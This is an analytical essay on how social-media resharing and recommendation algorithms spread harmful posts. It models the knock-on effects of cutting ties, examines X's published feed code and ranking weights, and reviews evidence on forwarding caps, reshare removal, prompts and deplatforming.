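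A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a post gets V first views from its author's followers. On average, each view leads to g further views through ties, because some readers reshare the post. It also leads to r further views through recommendation, because some readers' engagement prompts the platform to show the post to more people. Each of these new views has the same effect in turn, so the total is

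V + V(g + r) + V(g + r)² + … = V / (1 − g − r)

as long as g + r is below 1. If a platform stops all further spread through ties, g becomes 0 and V / (1 − r) views remain. The fraction of views prevented is then

1 − (1 − g − r) / (1 − r) = g / (1 − r)

These illustrative cases start with 1,000 first views:

| Illustrative values | Total views | Share of later views that come through ties | Total without spread through ties | Reduction |
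|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.4, r = 0.4 | 5,000 | 50% | 1,667 | 67% |
| g = 0.1, r = 0.7 | 5,000 | 12.5% | 3,333 | 33% |
| g = 0.1, r = 0.85 | 20,000 | 10.5% | 6,667 | 67% |

When g is 0.1 and r is 0.85, ties supply about a tenth of the later views, but removing them cuts total views by two-thirds. The post gets 2,000 views through ties and 17,000 through recommendation. Without ties, it loses those 2,000 views and 11,333 of the recommended ones, which depended on someone earlier in the chain seeing the post through a tie.

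In this model, cutting ties would therefore reduce views by more than the share that arrives through ties. If that share is g, an estimate that ignores knock-on effects would be a reduction of g. The true reduction is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − r), which is 1.7 when r is 0.4 and 6.7 when r is 0.85.

This weakens the argument that a sharing limit matters less as recommendation grows. The argument holds if the platform would have shown the post to the same strangers without friends sharing it. But if its recommendations build on the views that friends supply, each of those views adds more to the post's spread as recommendation gets stronger.

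A partial limit can also prevent many views. Halving g from 0.1 to 0.05 prevents 20% of views when r is 0.7 and 50% when r is 0.85. Recommendation is still the better target in both cases. With g at 0.1, removing it would prevent a fraction r / (1 − g) of views, which is 78% when r is 0.7 and 94% when r is 0.85. Removing ties entirely would achieve the same reduction as removing recommendation only if g and r were equal.

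### Where the model is too simple

The model works only if g + r is below 1, and the evidence from Twitter makes this a reasonable assumption for most posts. But Goel and colleagues counted repostings, not views, and did not measure recommendations. Platforms do not appear to publish either g or r for harmful posts. Small errors in r would matter, because the predicted reduction rises steeply as r approaches its limit. With g at 0.1, the predicted reduction is 50% if r is 0.8 and 83% if r is 0.88.

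Saturation works in the other direction. The formula assumes an endless supply of new readers, but a platform eventually runs out of interested people. Suppose the post with 20,000 potential views can get only 8,000 before this happens. Cutting ties would still leave about 6,667 views, a reduction of 17% instead of 67%. For a post that will reach nearly everyone who might care about it, a sharing limit may mostly delay exposure, which can still be useful if it gives fact-checkers time to respond.

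People also vary in susceptibility, but the model treats every view as average. Recommenders try to show a post first to those most likely to engage, so r probably falls as the post reaches less interested people. People are more likely to reshare what close friends post, so a view through a close friend may contribute more to spread than a recommended one. If so, cutting ties would reduce spread more than the formula predicts. And if people reshare only after several contacts have, the effects of individual views can't simply be added up. A small cut in ties might then have no effect, or it might push the network out of the cascade window and stop the spread altogether.

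Similarity between friends affects the estimate of g. Suppose that researchers put g at 0.1 and r at 0.85, but the platform would have recommended the post to half of the people who saw it through ties. Removing the ties then effectively raises r to 0.9, and the post gets 10,000 views instead of 20,000. This is a reduction of 50%, rather than the 67% calculated from the original figures. An experiment that hides friends' posts, like the one by Bakshy and colleagues, could measure this overlap directly if it also recorded whether the same posts later reached people by recommendation.

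Finally, r may change when g does. If the ranking counts reshares as a sign of interest, a sharing limit also makes recommendations less likely. With g at 0.1 and r at 0.7, cutting ties prevents 33% of views if r stays the same, but 50% if the loss of reshares lowers r to 0.6. The platform might instead fill the gaps in people's feeds with more recommended posts, including the harmful one. If that raised r to 0.75, cutting ties would prevent only 20% of views.

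## Do recommenders still depend on the follow graph?

How much a sharing limit achieves depends partly on whether recommendations rely on ties between users. X is the best platform for checking this because it was the first very large one to publish its feed's code in detail. In X's newest code, a post can become a candidate for a reader's feed even if its author has no connection to the reader. But following an account still raises its posts in the ranking and exempts them from many filters. The feed also influences whom people follow.

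### Two separate code bases

X has published two code bases, and findings about one do not automatically hold for the other. X released the older one, the-algorithm, in March 2023 and updated it in July 2023 and September 2025. The newer one, x-algorithm, is a rewrite. X released it on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and revised it on 15 May. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights and the filtering rules on 13 August.

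Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the older code as it stood after the September 2025 update. It has about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the component that made it. They did not analyse the newer code, partly because X's help pages still referred to the older code.

### Follows in the older code

For each request, the older system gathered about 1,700 candidate posts. Some came from accounts the reader followed, and about 35 other sources supplied posts from accounts they didn't follow. Several of these sources relied on estimates of the reader's interests. One tool, SimClusters, sorted some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities and scored how closely a post matched the reader's interests.

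The system also gave every account a reputation score, TweepCred, computed from the follow graph. It uses PageRank, a method that Google developed for web pages, in which an account ranks highly if other highly ranked accounts follow it. The code converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100:

TweepCred = 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank)

The scale is logarithmic, so an account with ten times the PageRank scores only 12 points more. The code then subtracts points from accounts that follow many people but have few followers. It also gives verified accounts the largest possible starting weight.

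The follow graph could therefore affect how a post ranked even for a reader with no tie to its author. But TweepCred could influence the 2025 feed only as one of the inputs to the ranking model. X did not publish that model, so TweepCred's effect may have been large or negligible.

The model predicted 15 kinds of engagement, and the system took a weighted sum of the predictions. It then multiplied the total by 0.75 if the reader did not follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post was a reply. A reply from an account the reader did not follow therefore needed an initial total about 1.8 times that of an original post from a followed account to rank equally. These values are the defaults in the code, and X could override them on the live system.

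### The 2023 social-proof rule

The 2023 code also contained a stricter test based on ties. Posts from accounts the reader did not follow needed "social proof", meaning that someone the reader followed had liked the post or followed its author. The system dropped posts without social proof, however high their predicted interest to the reader.

Suppose that a reader follows 200 accounts, and that each of them independently has a probability p of having liked the post or followed its author. The post then qualifies with probability

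1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

If p is 1 in 100,000, as it might be for an unknown author, the probability is 0.2%. If p is 1 in 1,000, it is 18%, and for a celebrity with a p of 1 in 100, it is 87%. The rule would have kept out nearly all posts by obscure strangers and few by famous ones. People tend to follow others like themselves, so the real probability would be higher within the author's own community and lower outside it. A rumour could still have spread through the community where it started, but less easily beyond it.

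X's July 2023 code also exempted authors with a blue checkmark from the rule by default, and anyone could get a checkmark with a paid subscription.

The rule is still in the 2025 code, but nothing in the live feed calls it. Bekavac and Mayer found this by checking whether each component connected to the feed that users received. Without that check, they write, they would have reported mechanisms that X no longer ran. Even in July 2023, the part of the system that contained the rule was off by default, so the code alone can't show whether most readers' feeds ever applied it.

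### How the newer feed finds and ranks posts

The newer system has two main sources of candidate posts. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the reader follows, including their replies and reposts (X's name for reshares). Phoenix searches for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow.

Phoenix represents each reader and each post as a list of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the reader's. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for cooking and one for politics. A reader who mostly likes recipes might be (0.9, 0.2), a bread video (0.8, 0.1) and a campaign speech (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.74 for the video and 0.27 for the speech, so Phoenix retrieves the video, regardless of who follows its creator. The real lists are much longer, with 256 numbers even in the miniature model that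 X released in May, and their numbers don't have such readable meanings.

A single model, also part of Phoenix, then ranks the posts from both sources using the reader's history of likes, replies and shares. It scores each post independently of the other candidates. Followed accounts have no reserved places in the feed.

This looks like the algorithmic model Narayanan describes, but ties can still influence it indirectly. A reader's history consists of responses to posts that the feed showed, and many of those came from followed accounts. The ranking model also receives each author's identity, according to Mintlify's *Scoring and ranking*, which documents the January code. It could therefore learn that a reader usually likes a certain friend's posts, so the ranking might still favour familiar accounts even if X deleted every explicit follow signal.

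X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules from the system. That is hard to reconcile with its later releases. The May revision added data on mutual follows (pairs of accounts that follow each other), and the August revision included a bonus that depends on them.

Follows also affect what the platform filters out. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August release, describes two sets of visibility rules, under which a post by an account the reader follows skips 26 of the checks that a stranger's post must pass. Some of these checks use spam detectors that catch as much as possible and so make more mistakes. X accepts those mistakes when it recommends strangers' posts, but not when they would hide something the reader asked to see. Similarly, Facebook's 2020 rule barred posts rated false from recommendations but let friends see them. In both cases,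 a harmful post that the filters catch can spread only through ties.

### When a stranger's post wins

The newer code also lowers the scores of strangers' posts. The January release contained the out-of-network factor but not its value. In August, X published a value of 0.75, the same as the default in the older code.

The example below shows the effect with two posts competing for one place. The probabilities are invented, but the weights (0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 1 for a repost) come from the August release, as listed in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). The example sets the many other terms in the real formula to zero.

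| Post | Predicted like | Predicted reply | Predicted repost | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe by a followed account | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Rumour by a stranger | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.028 |

The rumour would win on the weighted sum alone, but the 0.75 factor lowers its score to 0.021, so the recipe wins narrowly. In general, with a factor of f, a stranger's post wins only if its weighted sum is more than 1/f times its rival's. That means over a third more when f is 0.75 and over twice as much when f is 0.5.

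The August code also applies the 0.75 factor to replies and reposts from followed accounts. If the recipe reached the reader as a friend's repost, it would score 0.0165 and rank below the rumour.

The other rule, the mutual-follow bonus, raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for an original post by someone who also follows the reader. With the bonus, the recipe would score 0.052, and the rumour would need a weighted sum above 0.069 to beat it. The bonus helps friends only when the model predicts a reply, so it may also favour a friend's provocative post over a friend's dull one.

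None of these rules depends on whether a post is true. If the followed account had posted the rumour and the stranger had posted the recipe, the out-of-network factor would have favoured the rumour.

### Reposts and new follows as ranking signals

A repost makes a post a candidate for the resharer's followers through Thunder, even if Phoenix would never have matched it to them. The predicted probability that each reader will repost it then adds to its score.

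Which friend reshared a post seems to matter less. In the January code that Mintlify reproduces, the model scores a repost using the original post and its author, not the person who reposted it. Bakshy and colleagues found that close friends were individually more persuasive than distant ones, so a prediction that leaves out the friend may miss part of why people reshare. Since at least August, reposts have also received the same discount as strangers' posts. A reshare on X therefore makes a post eligible for more feeds but gives it no ranking preference over recommendations.

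The formula gives a predicted repost a modest weight. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that a retweet counted twice as much as a like in a document from the 2023 release, and the ratio was the same in August 2026. The August weight for a repost was 1, compared with 5 for sharing a post by direct message and 20 for copying its link. A 1-in-2,000 chance that a reader will copy the link adds as much to the score as a 1-in-100 chance of a repost. Removing the weight on public reposts would therefore leave most of the formula's reward for sharing in place.

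The weights apply to the predicted probability of each action, so a post does not gain 20 points each time someone copies its link. According to comments in the code, rare actions have larger weights partly because their probabilities are so small.

The formula also weights the probability that the reader will follow the author at 4, eight times the weight of a like, so the feed favours posts likely to create new ties. Once a reader follows a recommended stranger, the feed stops discounting that author's original posts for that reader, and those posts skip the 26 extra checks. One successful recommendation can therefore bring an author many later views that a breakdown by source would count as coming from a tie.

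### What the published code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer list 13 points at which the older code depends on something X did not publish. The most important omissions are the ranking models and the values of the 30 weights, which are all set to zero in the public version. The code shows that X could reward replies or reposts, but not whether it did.

For the newer code, X has filled part of this gap. The January and May releases withheld the production weights, but the August release included them. The weights have changed repeatedly since. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that between August and December the penalty for a predicted "not interested" response rose from 43.2 to 55.72, while the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from about 86 times the weight on a like to about 79 times. An analysis based on the August values would already be out of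 date, and one that tracked only the penalty would miss its fall relative to a like.

The full production model, which makes the predictions that the weights multiply, is still missing. If the model has learned that false posts attract replies, the published formula will not show that. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* similarly argues that the unclear role of X's Grok model limits what the public can learn from the code released in 2026.

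Outsiders also cannot run the whole system to check. Aras reports in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that the code for assembling the feed in the May release does not compile, because 16 of its files refer to a module that X left out.

The public code also does not prove what runs on X's servers. Elon Musk, X's owner, said in 2023 that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, yet the older repository received only two substantial updates in the next two and a half years. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system matches it. Such a review would be more useful than further code. But even if the two matched perfectly, the review would show only how the feed works, not how many people see harmful posts because of it.

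### How recommenders build the follow graph

The recommender also affects the follow graph. X suggests accounts to follow within the feed, and Twitter began showing a "Who to Follow" box in 2010. If people accept these suggestions, a feed limited to followed accounts will still partly reflect the recommender's choices.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested this on Twitter before the 2022 US midterm elections. They created 20 accounts that each began by following one Senate candidate. For half of them, the researchers logged in twice a day and followed everyone Twitter suggested. The other half followed accounts retweeted by people they already followed. Each account stopped adding people once it followed about as many as a typical real follower of the same candidate, which took three to eight weeks.

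Accounts that grew through Twitter's suggestions had more tightly knit networks than accounts that grew through retweets. Among accounts that started with a Democrat, those using suggestions had 18% of the possible follow links between the people they followed, compared with 7% for those using retweets. For accounts that started with a Republican, the figures were 19% and 13%. The suggested accounts were also more likely to follow one another back.

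Many people would call such a network an echo chamber, but its politics were more mixed:

| Starting candidate and method | Followed accounts leaning the same way | False or misleading election tweets, as a share of all available |
|---|---|---|
| Republican, Twitter's suggestions | 20% | 0.21% |
| Republican, retweets | 79% | 0.74% |
| Republican, real followers | 43% | 0.62% |
| Democrat, Twitter's suggestions | 41% | 0.076% |
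| Democrat, retweets | 51% | 0.065% |
| Democrat, real followers | 47% | 0.11% |

The method made a large difference for Republican starts but almost none for Democratic starts. In the week of the election, the Republican-start accounts grown through retweets had about 1,440 false or misleading tweets available to them on average, 14 times as many as those grown through suggestions. Part of the reason is that the accounts found through retweets posted nearly three times as many tweets a year as the suggested ones, so following them brought in more tweets of every kind. The share of available tweets that were false or misleading was still about three and a half times as high for the accounts grown through retweets.

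This is evidence against the idea that friend ties are a safe alternative to recommendation. People who find new accounts through their friends' retweets may end up following the prolific sharers who supply most false posts. But the study is small, with only five accounts in each group, and Twitter suspended one account. The accounts never liked or posted anything, so Twitter had little information about them beyond whom they followed. The study also counted posts by the followed accounts rather than posts that appeared in a feed. Twitter changed owners during the study and has since replaced its algorithm, so these results are best read as evidence about the earlier platform.

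They also do not show that account suggestions are harmless. Duskin and colleagues cite a simulation in which suggestions designed to diversify people's connections included more accounts that spread COVID-19 misinformation. A tightly knit network could also either limit or help later cascades. If readers follow many of the same accounts, a reshare often reaches people who could already have seen the post, which limits the spread of anything people pass on after seeing it once. But repeated exposure helps spread behaviour that people adopt only after several of their contacts have.

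More recent evidence suggests that ranking posts can also change the follow graph. Nature Asia (2026) summarises an experiment in which people assigned to X's algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving people from that feed to a chronological one had little effect on whom they followed, so the changes appear to last.

### Graph controls inside the ranking

An operator could use several of these mechanisms to limit harmful posts without removing the reshare button or recommendations. The most obvious option is to lower the out-of-network factor. X's code already has an optional setting for new users, off by default, that multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001. A factor that small would rank nearly every post by a followed account above every post by a stranger. It would not restrict the feed to followed accounts, because it changes the order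 of posts without removing any. If a feed has 35 places and the reader's followed accounts have produced only ten posts, strangers' posts can still fill the other 25.

A smaller change is harder to predict, because its effect depends on how many strangers' posts score just above the cut-off for the feed. Suppose that X lowers the factor from 0.75 to 0.5, which raises the score that a stranger's post needs by half. If the number of posts that clear a given score is proportional to 1/scoreᵃ, the fraction that still qualify is

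(0.5 / 0.75)ᵃ

This is 67% if a is 1 and 20% if a is 4. The real loss would be smaller, because the cut-off falls as strangers' posts drop out. X has not published the distribution of scores, so nobody outside the company can say which value of a is closer to the truth.

Showing fewer strangers' posts also helps only if those posts are more harmful than the ones that replace them. Suppose that half of a feed comes from followed accounts, and that 1% of posts from those accounts are harmful, compared with 0.5% of strangers' posts. Raising the followed share to 70% would increase harmful exposure from 0.75% of views to 0.85%. If the two rates were swapped, it would fall to 0.65%. In the studies of Twitter's feeds from 2022 and 2024, the results for low-quality links and toxic posts went in different directions, so one setting could easily reduce one harm and increase another.

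A more targeted change would be to lower the discount factor from 0.75 to 0.5 for reposts alone, which would act as a limit on sharing without demoting friends' original posts. An operator could also cut the weight on predicted reposts, but this would demote every post that people are likely to share, including useful warnings, and would leave the larger rewards for private sharing in place.

Bringing back the social-proof rule would make it harder, but not impossible, for little-known strangers to reach people's feeds. It would do little against well-known accounts, and a paid exemption would weaken it further. It might also encourage people to follow or like in bulk to make posts qualify.

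Mick describes another control that X has built but not switched on. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post received more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, or far more clicks on its link than usual. X calls this pattern "negativity". False posts on Facebook spread through unusually long reshare chains, but so did suspicious-looking posts that turned out to be true. X's control could demote a missing-person appeal, and it would not affect a false post from an account the reader follows.

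Operators could also influence which ties form, for example by leaving repeat sharers of false posts out of account suggestions or by lowering the weight on predicted follows. This would work slowly because it would not affect existing follows. Reweighting TweepCred or other measures of an author's position in the graph is riskier, because giving well-connected authors an advantage might suppress new spam accounts but would also help established accounts that spread falsehoods.

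X does not appear to have published a test of how any of these controls affects harmful exposure. Comparisons of the algorithmic feed with a chronological one change the candidates, weights and filters at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of the out-of-network factor. An ordinary experiment that changed the factor for randomly chosen readers would also miss some of the effect, because those readers would reshare different posts to people in the comparison group.

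The August code can assign each pair of post and reader to a fixed group and withhold a chosen percentage of these pairs, though the percentage is currently zero. If X withheld a random sample of the posts that arrive through ties, it could count how many of the affected readers still received the same post by recommendation, and how many further views were lost because they did not reshare it. Both numbers are inputs to the simple model of ties and recommendations, and X could measure them separately for posts that fact-checkers later rated false.

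## Do limits on resharing and forwarding reduce harmful exposure?

Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter have all made it harder for people to pass on posts or messages, and people generally shared less as a result. In the best experiment, users whose feeds contained no reshares saw less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also ended up knowing less about the news. The evidence that any of these changes reduces harm is much weaker.

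Fewer reshares, less exposure and less harm are three different outcomes. Suppose a limit cuts the reshares of a rumour from 100 to 50. If the lost reshares came mostly from people with few friends, views might fall only from 10,000 to 9,000. If the people who missed the rumour would have ignored it anyway, the limit prevented little harm. Platforms mostly publish figures on reshares, which are the easiest of the three to count.

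### How the limits work

A forwarding cap limits how many chats a person can send a message to at once, so it affects only people who would have exceeded it. If 90 people each forward a message to one chat and ten people each forward it to 20, the total is 290 forwards. A cap of five reduces the total to 140 and a cap of one reduces it to 100, both without restricting the 90 people who forward to one chat.

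Under demotion by distance, users can still reshare a post, but the platform ranks a reshare lower once it reaches a chosen depth, or number of steps from the original post. Fewer of the resharer's friends then see it.

A prompt adds a step before resharing, such as a box for adding a comment. It should mainly stop people who share on impulse.

Platforms can also rank posts from heavy sharers lower or remove those accounts. Removing an account stops its own posts as well as its reshares, so it can also prevent views that come from broadcast and recommendation.

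### Facebook feeds without reshares

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment during the 2020 US presidential election. For *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some consenting Facebook users to a feed with no reshared posts from friends, Groups or Pages, while a control group kept the usual feed. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December, according to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*, so it covered the vote and the dispute over the result.

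Guess and colleagues report that reshares made up more than a quarter of the posts Facebook users saw, so removing them was a large change. Most of those reshares had never gone viral, so the trial removed much ordinary sharing along with the few posts that spread widely.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Meta advertised the study to 14.6 million users, of whom 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to participate. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more, so removing reshares cut time on Facebook by about 5%. Users in the group without reshares did not move to other platforms in significant numbers.

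Feeds without reshares contained less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. Users clicked and reacted less and made fewer visits to partisan news sites. Iyer reports a fall from 6.2% to 2.5% for untrustworthy news sources. Those figures probably describe political news in general, because untrustworthy sources supplied less than 1% of all views in the experiment on like-minded sources, which covered the same three months.

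The feeds also became slightly less partisan. The share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 51.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 19.7%. The share from sources that leaned neither way rose from 22.6% to 26.2%.

Removing reshares had no detectable effect on political polarisation, how accurately people judged factual claims, trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate, or support for political violence. The only clear change was that participants without reshares knew less about recent news. This effect was clear within the sample but less certain once the researchers weighted the results to represent all US users.

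The loss of knowledge makes sense if reshares bring people more good information than bad. According to Iyer, reshares helped users encounter reliable political news and, to a somewhat lesser degree, content from untrustworthy sources. Removing all reshares was therefore a poor way to target falsehoods, even though it reduced exposure to them.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports a more targeted trial with a similar result. The experiment cut feed exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70%, with no measurable effect on its planned outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content. This is good evidence that a few months of lower exposure does little to change the average adult's political attitudes during an election. It doesn't show that exposure is harmless, because some harms depend on a few people acting on what they see. If a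 rumour leads 20 people to attack a stranger, a survey of thousands of other users will probably miss it.

### Why a trial on some users cannot test a limit for everyone

The trial removed reshares from a small sample of feeds, so it did not test the effect of removing them from all of Facebook. Users outside the sample went on resharing, and a post could still go viral among them, collect comments, rise in the ranking and then appear in a participant's feed as an original post from a Page or Group. If nobody could reshare, the post might never have become popular enough to appear there.

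Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that one person's outcome depends on what happens to other people. It affects measures of harm as well as exposure. A participant who missed a rumour on Facebook could still hear it from a friend who had seen it. People running pages also had no reason to stop writing posts designed to be reshared, since almost all of their audience could still reshare those posts.

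The simple model of ties and recommendations shows how much a small trial can miss when the limit is only partial. For a post with 1,000 first views and no recommendation, where each view leads to g more through ties, the number of views through reshares is

1,000 × g / (1 − g)

If g is 0.8, the post gets 4,000 views through reshares. A trial that hid half of all reshares from 1% of users would find that those users saw about 50% fewer reshared posts. If the platform hid half of all reshares from everyone, g would fall to 0.4 and the post would get 667 views through reshares, a reduction of 83%. With a g of 0.2, the platform-wide reduction would be 56%, close to the trial's result. The trial would underestimate the effect most for posts that spread in long chains, as false posts did on Facebook in 2020.

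Interference can also make a limit look more effective in a trial than it would be if it applied to everyone. Participants' friends did not face the limit, so they had no reason to get around it. If Facebook removed the share button for everyone, many people would probably copy the text or post a screenshot, and these copies would count as original posts.

Facebook also replaced the missing reshares with other posts. The proportion of friends' posts in the feed fell by 10 percentage points, while posts from Groups rose by 8 and posts from Pages by 2. As with showing fewer strangers' posts, the effect on harmful exposure depends on which posts are shown instead. If Group posts are harmful as often as the reshares they replace, harmful exposure would stay the same. Groups might also change if everyone lost reshares at once, in ways that the trial could not capture.

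The timing is another complication. Facebook's emergency measures for the election were already limiting some long reshare chains, which probably left the experiment with less viral content to remove. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, note that other academics raised the same objection to a related trial of chronological feeds.

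A better test would apply the limit to whole countries, or to groups of users with few ties to outsiders, and compare them with similar places or groups that kept normal sharing. Most of each person's friends would then face the same limit. But there are far fewer countries than users, so chance events such as a local election could easily distort the comparison.

### Forwarding caps on WhatsApp

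The messaging app WhatsApp shows the effect of a sharing limit when content spreads only through users' social ties. Messages appear in the order they arrive, and no ranking model recommends strangers' messages.

WhatsApp first limited forwarding in July 2018, after rumours about child abductors had led to mob lynchings in India. It let users forward a message to 20 chats at a time worldwide, but only five in India, where it also removed the quick forward button beside photos and videos (Fortune, 2018). In January 2019, after a six-month test, it extended the limit of five to the rest of the world (Fortune, 2019). In April 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, it cut the limit to one chat for messages that people had already forwarded many times (MIT Technology Review, *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation*, 2020).

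WhatsApp's own figures suggest that the caps greatly reduced forwarding. Gadgets 360 reports a 25% fall in forwards worldwide after the limit of five. Highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% two weeks after the limit of one, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

Some of that fall was automatic, because anyone who had been sending such messages to five chats at a time could now send each to only one, a reduction of 80%. People could get around the limit by pasting the text into one chat after another, and WhatsApp presumably counted the pasted text as a new message. There was no comparison group, and because WhatsApp encrypts messages, it could not check how many of the forwards that stopped had been false. The figures are good evidence that forwarding fell, but weak evidence that people saw less false information.

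The caps also limit how many chats a person can forward a message to at once, not how many people it reaches. When WhatsApp introduced them, a group could have 256 members, so one person could forward a message to five groups and reach up to 1,275 others. Even a cap of one chat does not guarantee that a message stops spreading. If a group has 200 other members and 1% of them forward the message to another group of the same size, each forward leads to two more.

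Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the caps using real networks. They joined public political groups around national elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and traced 784,000 different images through them. The Indian data covered 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users. They linked two groups if they shared a member.

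At each step of the simulation, a user who has seen a message has some chance of sharing it. Users who share it can forward it to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups, depending on the cap, and everyone in those groups sees it. Lower caps slowed the message's spread by a factor of about ten. The message still reached the whole connected network, and the researchers concluded that caps can delay highly viral misinformation but not stop it.

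The finding that limits delay a message's spread is more convincing than the finding that they fail to stop it. Users in the basic model never lose interest, so anyone who sees a message will eventually share it. With a 10% chance of sharing per step, a user has a 99.5% chance of sharing within 50 steps. Most people never forward most messages, and a model that ignores this will tend to show messages reaching everyone.

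Melo and colleagues partly corrected for this by giving messages a limited life. With a cap of five, a message that lasted 100 steps reached more than half of users, and one that lasted 150 steps reached nearly everyone. They did not compare different caps under this rule, though a delay should matter most when messages expire. About 80% of the real images disappeared within two days. When they used the actual time gaps between posts, a message reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes, but took more than two weeks to reach 80% of users in Indonesia. A cap that slowed spread tenfold might therefore stop many images in Indonesia but slow them too little in India, where automated posting seemed to be common.

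The simulation covers only public groups, while most WhatsApp conversations are private. Around the fiftieth step, many users had seen the message but few had shared it, which suggests that a more selective limit, disabling forwarding for that message alone, could still prevent much of its spread. WhatsApp would first have to learn that the message was harmful, perhaps from users' reports.

### Twitter's prompt to quote

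On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US election, Twitter began asking people to add a comment when they tried to retweet, hoping they would think about what they were sharing. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets (retweets with a comment) rose by 26%. The combined total fell by 20%.

These percentages imply that quote tweets were rare to begin with. If there were R retweets and Q quote tweets before the change, then

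0.23R − 0.26Q = 0.20(R + Q)

so Q is about 0.065R, or six or seven quote tweets for every 100 retweets. For every 23 retweets that people gave up, they wrote fewer than two extra quote tweets. The prompt therefore worked mainly by putting people off sharing. The extra comments were also thin: 45% were a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter dropped the prompt on 16 December.

Twitter said that the change had slowed misleading information by reducing sharing overall. This is plausible, but the company gave no separate figure for misleading tweets. If true and false retweets fell at the same rate, people would see fewer false ones, but these would still make up the same proportion of all retweets.

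The wording of a prompt may matter more than the extra click. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared several measures, including fact-checks and a confirmation click, in a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections. Reminding people about misinformation worked best, because it reduced the sharing of false news and increased the sharing of true news. A selective effect like this would be far better than Twitter's across-the-board reduction in sharing.

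An extra step before resharing does not always keep a post from spreading widely. Twitter made people click through a screen before retweeting tweets with warning labels, but the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics found that these tweets spread further than unlabelled ones. This is probably because Twitter labelled tweets that were already going to be popular, though the labels may also have attracted attention.

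### Demoting distant reshares on Facebook

In internal memos quoted by the Wall Street Journal (2021), Facebook researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Social Media Today describes internal research which found that 38% of views of links to misinformation and 65% of views of photos containing misinformation came after two reshares. The figure for posts from Pages was about 20%.

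On those figures, a demotion that halved views after two reshares would remove about a third of the views of false photos but only a tenth of the views of Page posts. This is reasonably selective, but false posts are rare, so most of the lost views would still be of harmless posts. If false photos made up 1% of a million views and everything else spread as Page posts did, the demotion would apply to 6,500 views of false photos and 198,000 views of other content, about 30 times as many.

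Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal document, describes a plan to test three measures in most of the countries that the company considered at highest risk of violence, excluding the United States. Staff planned to divide 3% of users among the measures and keep 1% as a control group for a month. One measure would demote posts at a reshare depth of two or more, another would slow posts that were moving quickly down a reshare chain, and the third would stop the ranking from rewarding predicted further sharing.

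None of these measures requires anyone to judge whether a post is true, which made them attractive in countries where Facebook had few fact-checkers and its automated classifiers worked poorly. The document describes the effects of both reshare measures on misinformation and inflammatory content as proven. In a comment below it, an employee wrote that Facebook had already used the depth demotion in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and seen it reduce inflammatory content. Another pointed out that the evidence linking depth to misinformation came only from the US.

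The document contains no results, so the size of any reduction remains unknown. The test also has the same weakness as the trial by Guess and colleagues. It included only a small percentage of each country's users, so the chains would have continued through everyone else.

### Removing accounts that share heavily

Facebook's staff also proposed acting against Pages that grew by reposting material that was already popular. According to Time, these Pages accounted for nearly two-thirds of the misinformation from Pages but less than a fifth of all Page views. Their content was therefore roughly eight times as likely to be misinformation as other Pages' content. Staff expected that acting against them would not reduce visits or likes, but Mark Zuckerberg appeared to discourage further research.

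Twitter went much further on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, when it removed Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) studied the effects using a panel of more than 500,000 active users. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) explains that the proportion of tweets with links to misinformation fell sharply, followers of the removed accounts reshared less misinformation, and many users who had spread false claims left Twitter voluntarily.

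We would expect link sharing to fall among followers if ties had been carrying the links. But people who followed those accounts probably resembled them, and the attack itself may have changed followers' behaviour more than other people's. McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate how much of the fall came from the removals because so much else happened that week. They counted links that people posted, so the result is strong evidence that sharing fell but only indirect evidence that exposure did.

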